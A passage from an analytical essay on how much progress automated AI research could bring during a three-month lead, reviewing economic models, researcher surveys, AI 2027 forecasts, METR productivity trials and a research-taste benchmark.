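The method looks at how companies responded as computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. If they can easily swap one for the other, they should buy so much more compute that its share of their spending rises, whereas the share should fall if they need the two in fixed proportions. Compute's share rose, and the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, was 2.58. On this estimate, extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute.

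Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are tests close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies shifted spending toward these experiments while their price rose, as they would if they couldn't do without them. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

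The same companies, over the same years, appear to face either no ceiling or the lowest one possible. The data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly.

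Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, cite a ratio of nine to one in favor of experiments, whereas the earlier paper used one to three. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an experiment. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first has better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

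A few months before their paper came out, Davidson had answered the argument that progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, he argued, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen over ten years. Progress should then have slowed, but it had not. This is his best reply, though it relies on the world's total, and a single company may have kept its own number of experiments steady. He also expects companies to learn more from small experiments, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many tests of a model of a given ability on the same chips.

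Davidson also objects that estimates of ρ account for adding workers but not for making them smarter or faster. A copy that thinks faster or has better research taste might get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's data have the same gap, since they count all employees equally. Economists have also estimated ρ mostly from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold. AI could change that ratio a thousandfold or more, and Davidson calls extrapolating that far heroic.

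He adds that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly has twice the workers can't use them well until it has changed its methods, so estimates over longer periods give a ρ closer to zero. Three months is a short time for any human organization, so the pessimistic short-run estimates would apply to a three-month lead. Davidson replies that fast-thinking AI might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. If the reorganization took six weeks, it would use up half of the three-month lead.

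Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor, he doubts the ceiling is below 10 and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He sees little difference between those two values in the early stages, when AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. At 1,000 times, though, the table gives a pace of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0, so a three-month lead would bring 2.5 or 8 progress-years.

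### How much labor a project can absorb at once

In the Jones model, a company can make technology advance arbitrarily fast by adding enough researchers. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks this cannot be right. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory trying to speed up production or lower its cost. The factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel, but they would first need to have such a simulator.

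Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people or AI systems divide up work, coordinate it and put the results back together. The scarcer of the two quantities sets the limit:

**Usable research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current tools can coordinate)**

The company in the earlier example runs 200,000 copies at a serial speed of 50, so in three months it could do 2.5 million raw labor-years of work. If its tools can coordinate only 20,000 copies on its main research project, the project can absorb only 250,000 labor-years in that time. If the tools improved fast enough to double the limit every month, the project would absorb about 580,000.

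A limit of this kind would change the net lead more than the parallelization penalty does. A rival with 20,000 equally fast copies and the same tools would make as much progress on that project as the leader would with 200,000. The leader could use its other copies elsewhere, but they would not help it pull ahead on the most important project, so it would gain more from better coordination tools than from more chips.

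The long-run outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit never matters and the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without end, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate only once.

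Trammell expects automation to raise the limit considerably at first. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. He gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents, as an example of parallelization technology. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make copies more varied than any human team, but today's copies are much less varied.

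Experiments also limit the pace of progress. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Only better technology, such as faster chips, reduces the time this sequence takes.

Nobody has measured the limit in Trammell's model. It could be so high that no company will reach it for years, or companies may have reached it already. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. The formula's sharp cutoff is a simplification, since real teams usually lose efficiency gradually.

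### Whether the multiplier grows during the lead

If the multiplier stays at 3, a three-month lead produces 0.75 progress-years. The multiplier could also rise during the lead, because research improves the AI and better AI does more research. But each improvement is harder to find than the one before, which counteracts that rise.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They estimated that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They also assumed that efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, roughly tripling every year. On these figures, progress accelerates if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

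The recent figure is about 9 percent per point, from a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The fourfold figure also measures uplift, which is larger than the gain in research productivity.

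The 9 percent is an average, and the benefit may have come late. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points and none in the first eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and all of it came in the last eight points, the recent figure would again be 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass 15 percent.

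Even then, the acceleration might not last. AI may be able to improve only some parts of the training process. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing power and AI improves only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a company whose supply of chips is fixed for the length of its lead might discover methods that it cannot yet use.

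Cunningham and colleagues represent AI's contribution to research with a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. The standard growth model doesn't make this distinction, so it implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

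Gains in efficiency and gains in capability can't replace each other. If AI only becomes more efficient, a company can run more copies, but they can do only the same tasks, and the tasks that only people can do limit progress. Gains in capability alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, the return on research has to exceed 1 for both kinds of improvement.

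Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half of the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. On these figures, software progress alone would cut the share of research that only people can do by about a quarter in three months. If the share started at 20 percent and nothing could replace the human work, the highest possible speed-up would rise from 5 times to 6.7 times during the lead.

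The efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that a small error could change whether progress keeps accelerating. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within the range of published estimates, progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. The model leaves out experiment compute, so a ceiling like the one in the CES function could stop the acceleration even if both returns were high enough.

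Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the pace after full automation, though they also leave out limits on compute and data. They averaged estimates from three fields of AI research. On these numbers, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by 31 percent. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, so the pace rises tenfold in about a year and a half. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, the pace would rise by only about 5 percent per doubling. Chan and colleagues' averages also imply a λ of 1.4, which would mean that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, a result that is hard to reconcile with any parallelization penalty.

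For a three-month lead, the starting pace matters more than the choice between these estimates. If the lead began at today's pace, the rival would catch up before the first doubling was complete, and the feedback would add very little. If automation had first raised the pace fivefold, as 50 times the workers would with a λ of 0.4, the first doubling would take less than a month. With the numbers from Chan and colleagues, about six doublings would then fit into the lead, equal to 27 months of progress at today's pace. Progress that fast would be in line with what Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. With Tadepalli's efficiency figure, between three and four doublings would fit, equal to about 16 months of progress at today's pace.

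## What researchers and forecasters estimate

The value of a three-month lead depends mostly on how fast research goes once AI has taken it over, and the economic models don't determine that speed. People who work on AI have tried to estimate it from what they know of the job, such as how long experiments run, how often bugs ruin them, and how much more the best researchers get done than average ones. Most of their estimates for a fully automated company are between 2 and 30 times the present pace, although its workforce would do hundreds or thousands of times as much work.

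### Reasoning from a slower company

Nobody has seen a company with thousands of times today's research labor, but people in the field can picture one with much less. The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt with help from Eli Lifland, compares three imaginary AI companies and uses the smaller case to judge the larger one.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
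|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | all at today's median | a normal mix | all on a par with the world's 100 best |
| Raw labor-years | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| H100 chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Each company gets the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100s for a year, so only the labor differs. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by copies with a serial speed of 50. Its workforce would match the leader's in the earlier examples, with 200,000 copies that do 2.5 million raw labor-years of work in three months.

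Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least as much as moving from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows it. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore expect AutomatedCorp to make at least 10 times as much algorithmic progress as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. AutomatedCorp would do 2,500 times as much raw labor as NormalCorp. At 20 times the normal pace, a three-month lead, which contains 2.5 million raw labor-years, would bring five years of algorithmic progress.

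SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. The two steps are deliberately unequal because extra workers help less in a larger group. With a parallelization exponent of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, each step changes the effective number of workers about threefold. Serial speed changes 50-fold in both steps.

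Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp hardly any faster than NormalCorp must also think that today's companies happen to be near the point where extra labor stops helping. Greenblatt accepts that AI companies might have struck such a balance between staff and chips, just as a wheat field yields far less with a hundredth of its usual water but little more with a hundred times as much. He doubts that the balance is so delicate, because research compute grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. He also imagines aliens who work at a fiftieth of human speed. NormalCorp would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they would have the same grounds for thinking that more labor couldn't help.

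Commenters on the essay found an asymmetry between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp. One wrote that SlowCorp's staff would have no idea what to do with 625,000 H100s each, because AI companies have built their methods around today's ratio of people to chips. An ordinary training run takes longer than the week SlowCorp has. A company that had always been short of people would have learned to finish training in a day and to automate the tuning that staff now do by hand. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter couldn't guess by how much. AutomatedCorp's methods would also fit its workforce badly, but it would have plenty of labor to change them.

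This objection weakens the estimate but doesn't overturn it. Suppose unsuitable methods alone would halve SlowCorp's output. The shortage of labor would then explain only a fivefold loss, and the same reasoning would support a fivefold gain at AutomatedCorp instead of a tenfold one.

One critic argued that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, which reversed Whitfill and Wu's result when they were taken into account. A defender of the essay suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for training runs a thousand times smaller and run many experiments close to that size. The defender estimated that this would set the company back a little over four years in algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would need more than ten weeks to recover that progress, which is most of a three-month lead. The critic also doubted that experiments on models as weak as GPT-2 could have led to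 tool use or step-by-step reasoning.

A thousand research groups working in parallel might also find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the commenter who raised this preferred the tenfold estimate to the twentyfold one. Duplication does little to reduce the gain from speed, but another commenter doubted that gain too. This commenter compared the copies to people with much more time to think between experiments, and thought the returns to that extra thinking diminish steeply. Researchers develop their taste mostly by running experiments, and thinking faster doesn't give them more results to learn from.

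The essay is more useful for finding inconsistencies in people's views than for estimating the gain from automation. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do half as well as NormalCorp can use the same reasoning to predict a small gain.

### What researchers expect to wait for

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews that put a similar scenario to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Every employee gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labor. Its compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips. The researchers chose a project of their own that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated the speedup for AI progress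 as a whole.

| Researcher | Own project | 3 to 5 years' worth of progress | 10 or more years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | no estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | no estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 | 5 to 10 |

If we use each researcher's answer for the shortest period, the geometric mean speedup is about 5, so a three-month lead would bring about 15 months of progress. The individual answers imply anywhere from four and a half months to five years. Researcher 4 expected a burst of easy gains followed by a slowdown, while Researcher 5 expected the pace to pick up later. This difference matters because the lead would end before any later period began.

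Most of the five researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more workers would not help enormously. Another warned that small tests can mislead, since training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Progress would be slower still in robotics and other fields that need data from the physical world. One researcher thought the copies should focus on building laboratories that return results quickly.

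They disagreed much more about how far labor could get around these obstacles. If no experiment ever had a bug, Researcher 5 thought experimental work would go 5 percent faster, while Researchers 3 and 4 thought it would go two to five times as fast. Researchers 3 and 4 both expected a large multiplier overall, but for incompatible reasons. Researcher 3 expected better allocation of people and chips to speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered.

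The answers are also inconsistent. Davidson and Houlden report that the separate gains imply an average 14-fold speed-up, almost three times what the same people estimated when asked for the total. The separate gains probably overlap. For example, a company that cancels a pointless experiment gains nothing more from removing the bugs in it.

Much depends on whether AI could choose better experiments, because that would get around the limit described by Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, point out that if each experiment taught a company twice as much, progress would double without any experiment running faster. One of Forethought's interviewees saw little room for improvement, because many researchers already choose well and noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might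 find more of them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much staff quality matters. The median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose staff were all at the median. Better choice of experiments alone would account for a factor of 3.25. If that is right, ordinary researchers have a lot of room to improve despite the noise in experiments. However, these figures are the judgments of a few acquaintances about a hypothetical company.

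Forethought's interviewers found their five interviewees through their professional networks, and describe them as most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviewees' hopes may also have affected their answers. One was glad to hear that others considered compute a bottleneck, because an explosion driven by software alone "just sounds terrifying". In March 2024, none of the five could have had much experience directing AI agents on research, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

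### How the forecasts reuse the same answers

Davidson and Houlden defined full automation as the interview scenario, with 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed. They assumed that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute, so software would have to improve ten times as fast for AI as a whole to advance five times as fast through software alone.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up in software progress |
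|---|---|
| Forethought's interviews, question about the total | 10 |
| Forethought's interviews, separate gains combined | 28 |
| Poll about working with less compute | 21 |
| Simple economic formula | 15 |
| AI 2027's list of gains from automating coding | 5 |
| AI 2027's list of gains from automating all research | 417 |

The economic formula treats the speed of workers and the number of workers separately. If labor and compute are equally important, workers who are 30 times as fast make software progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. If the parallelization exponent is 0.6, having 30 times as many workers speeds up progress by a further factor of 2.8, for a combined factor of 15.

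Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the multiplier, with a median of 8, lower than all but one of the figures in the table. They reasoned that weaker AI would have taken the easiest gains before full automation arrived. They gave each doubling within the range the same probability, so a multiplier between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

These multipliers apply only to software. If software improves 8 times as fast while compute stays fixed, AI as a whole advances 4 times as fast, so a three-month lead amounts to one progress-year before any feedback from better AI. The same lead amounts to four progress-years at the top of the range and three months of progress at the bottom, where faster software only offsets the lack of compute growth. With feedback included, Davidson and Houlden give a 10 percent chance of ten or more years of progress within four months.

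Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast, part of the AI 2027 scenario, gives a separate multiplier for each of four levels of AI ability. Each multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress would be than if people worked without AI's help.

| Level of AI | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human coder | 5 | 1.25 years |
| Matches the best human AI researcher | 25 | 6.25 years |
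| Vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250 | about 60 years |
| Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | 500 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected that at the coder level, writing code would become about 100 times as fast but research only about 5 times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and chips would still have to run them. The factor of 5 is the product of several guesses. For instance, a company that could write code almost instantly could give all its chips to its most important project for a while. Today, those chips would sit idle while the team programmed. They guessed that this change alone would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

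They used three methods to estimate the researcher level. Multiplying a longer list of separate gains gave 417, which felt too high to them, so they gave it little weight. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

The estimate of 26 began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60 percent of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because frontier companies depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who are 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their thinking, so they would progress 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. Extrapolating from the poll's 60 percent would have given about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for their quality, and roughly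 halved the result because copies of one model share blind spots.

The estimate of 24 comes from Forethought's interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average answer of 5 to get a figure for software alone and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but they agree partly because both use a quality factor taken from the survey of eight friends.

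Davidson and Houlden's table contains much less independent evidence than its six rows suggest. The top two rows rest on the same five interviews, the figure of 21 comes from the poll of six people, and the last two rows are Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guesses. Even the slow corporations essay, which Davidson and Houlden cite as support for a large multiplier, takes AutomatedCorp's size and speed from AI 2027. Forecasts that give a multiplier of about 10 or 20 are therefore partly based on each other.

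The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 have even less evidence behind them, because no one Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed had any experience of a researcher better than the best human. They reached 250 by assuming that AI could surpass the best researchers by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best, with each gap worth the survey's factor of 3.25. They then multiplied 250 by 8 to get 2,000.

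Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected slower progress between these levels. Four of the forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years for going from the best human coder to the best human researcher, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation. Three forecasters said the next step would take one year, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation. If the forecasters are right, a three-month lead would probably fall within a single level.

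### Retraining and other delays

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaces this AI 2027 forecast with a more detailed model from the same group. The new model assumes a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation, which is a large part of why the group's median date for fully automated coding is now about three to five years later.

The new model treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Once AI has taken over the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because a company can write tests far faster than its chips can run them. Any large further gain has to come from better taste. A leader with a hundred thousand excellent AI programmers and mediocre AI scientists would have a huge number of raw labor-years but a modest multiplier. The simulated outcomes range from a takeoff that lasts a few months to one that stalls until the company gets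 more compute.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time it takes to train an AI model, which the group had been leaving out. Including it lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden had tried a version of their own model that included retraining and found that their broad conclusions still held.

Brendan Halstead suspected that the model was missing other delays of the same kind, since real AI research has many more steps than any set of equations. He therefore gave a 25 percent probability to unknown serial bottlenecks that would make the takeoff last at least six months. By takeoff he meant the time from fully automated coding to AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If such bottlenecks exist, a leader three months ahead can get at most halfway through the takeoff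 before its rival starts. Halstead chose the round figure of six months by judgment, but the model had lacked the retraining step until that summer, which is a good reason to expect further omissions.

In December 2025, however, Lifland put the chance of a takeoff within a year at 30 percent, above the model's 26 percent, because the model left out AI's contribution to making better chips and the option of moving research toward questions that need less compute.

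Lifland and colleagues also compared AI 2027 with events and found that events had moved about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. That is a respectable record for a forecast of dates, though the group moved its dates much earlier in November. The comparison provides little evidence about a multiplier of 25 or 250, because no company had reached the stage to which those multipliers apply.

### How far the sceptics disagree

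Ege Erdil, who helped run Epoch AI before co-founding the automation company Mechanize, is a well-known sceptic of a sudden acceleration. He debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 percent and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, though neither thought the gap was huge. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel had titled the opening chapter of an earlier interview with Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu "AGI will take another 3 decades".

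Researchers disagree about what labor can achieve much more than those probabilities suggest. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that software improvements alone would increase AI's efficiency less than tenfold before progress stalled. Davidson and Houlden estimate that chips and algorithms together have recently produced a roughly tenfold gain each year. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a leader with a fixed supply of chips could therefore get at most about one progress-year out of its lead, even if it did a billion raw labor-years.

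The most important number is the return on research, meaning how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Erdil and Barnett think it is near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's is 4. Davidson and Houlden began with a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They raised it to 4 because better algorithms also make AI more capable, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because a company with a fixed supply of chips can't discover methods that work only with more chips, and because software should get harder to improve as it nears its limits. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they span almost the whole gap between Erdil and Barnett's estimate and Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

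Larger panels would average out individual differences, but the wording of a question can affect the results more than the number of respondents. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Progress multipliers are less familiar than dates, and forecasters use the term for software progress in one study and for all AI progress in another. That difference alone can change an answer twofold.

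Researchers' judgments are most trustworthy when they concern things the researchers have experienced, such as losing a week to a bug or having a job stuck in a queue for chips. That experience is good evidence that 900 times as much labor would produce far less than 900 times the progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress would be 3 or 20 times as fast, because no one has worked in a company with that much labor. Greenblatt doubts that anyone could become confident about the returns to extra labor without experiments that vary the amount of labor on a project.

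## What controlled experiments have measured

Experiments so far have been narrower than the kind Greenblatt had in mind. Researchers have timed programmers with and without AI, or compared a few agents with a few experts. The results still matter for every count of labor-years, because such counts rest on the assumption that an hour of work by an AI copy can replace an hour of work by an expert.

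### Programmers with and without AI

Early trials found large gains on artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server 56 percent faster with AI, but that job is short, self-contained and of a kind common in AI training data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers for METR and asked them for tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

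With AI, the tasks took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, which is an uplift of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of nearly 40 percent. Staff surveys of uplift at AI companies rely on the same kind of self-estimate that the developers got wrong in this study.

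These developers knew their projects unusually well and had to meet high standards. The AI they used is now long out of date. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. The trial may also have missed some of the work where AI helps most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

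This problem became much worse in the next trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18 percent less time (about 1.2 times as fast), and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less (about 1.04 times as fast). Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, at least for the $50 an hour on offer, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

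Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, for an uplift of 1.9. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured uplift is exactly 1. But 1.9 may overstate AI's value to the developer, who might never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task.

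An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing developers and tasks. Even with assumptions chosen to favor a large effect, it estimated a speed-up of only 20 percent. But no reanalysis can recover data on people who never joined, and METR calls its own data very weak evidence of how much uplift has grown.

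An uplift of 1.2 would add 50 labor-years at a company whose 1,000 programmers do 250 labor-years of work in three months. Counts based on chips give millions of labor-years. The figures differ so much because the trials measured AI as a tool for people, whose own time still limited the work, while the chip counts assume that copies of the AI work alone. METR's method broke down between these two cases, when some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another and then could not say how long either had taken.

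### When an agent's hours stop counting

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing people with AI agents working alone by measuring an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which it achieves as much as a person would for the same money. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Earlier tests had found this pattern on research tasks, where agents do well at first but run out of improvements sooner than people do.

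METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contestants told METR they had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together cut training time by 9.8 percent. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for other entries and arrived at about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent reduction, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

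METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR tried to reproduce them. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5 percent.

On this problem, the best agent matched the expert only up to a budget of $3,300, which buys 22 hours of expert work. Five days of an agent's running time would count as 120 hours of labor if we treated the agent as one person working around the clock, and as 1,200 hours if we also assumed it worked ten times as fast as a human.

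These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR could estimate only roughly:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (under 1 expert hour) | $160 (about 1 hour) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (22 hours) | $2,300 (15 hours) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (96 hours) | $9,400 (63 hours) |

A thousand agents that are each worth 22 expert hours are together worth less than 22,000, because a second run of the same agent would mostly find what the first one found. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which pickers who can reach only the lower branches soon strip them, and sending more pickers does not bring down the apples at the top. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants that were largely new combinations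 of the same few settings. But the maintainer liked some of the ideas, especially GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, and would have accepted about 70 percent of them.

An accurate count for agents like these would therefore multiply the horizon by the number of separate problems rather than the number of copies. A company with 1,000 problems of this kind would get 22,000 expert hours, or about 12 labor-years. A thousand more copies would add little unless the company could also find more problems for them.

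Several features of the test made the agents look worse than they might have otherwise. METR counted computing costs for the agents but left them out of the human estimate. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents could use 32 chips continuously. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, since the agents mainly lacked further ideas. The March record already included improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy gains. METR also did not test people working with agents, a combination that could do better than either alone.

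The horizon also becomes meaningless once an agent can keep making gains for at least as long as a person can. People would then not become better value at any budget, and an agent's work on such problems could be converted into expert hours without a cutoff. The models in METR's test had not reached that point, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

The standard growth model assumes that each advance takes more effort than the last. In the contest, however, the human labor needed for each further 1 percent improvement hardly changed as people cut training time from three minutes to one and a half. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

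### Choosing the next experiment

Until 2026, forecasters had to guess how good AI's research taste would be. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured it in *TasteVal* on eight research tasks, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published one similar task that was not in the test. The task is to choose the best 500 million tokens for training a small language model, out of a pool of 5 billion in nine languages.

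In each run, the AI model under test describes experiments in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out and reports the results, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. The model can use one H100 GPU for 40 hours and has to finish within five days. It runs one experiment at a time, with no set limit on how much it can think in between.

Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, did the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

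Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4's was 0.03 in 2023. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) after that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score because the results for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

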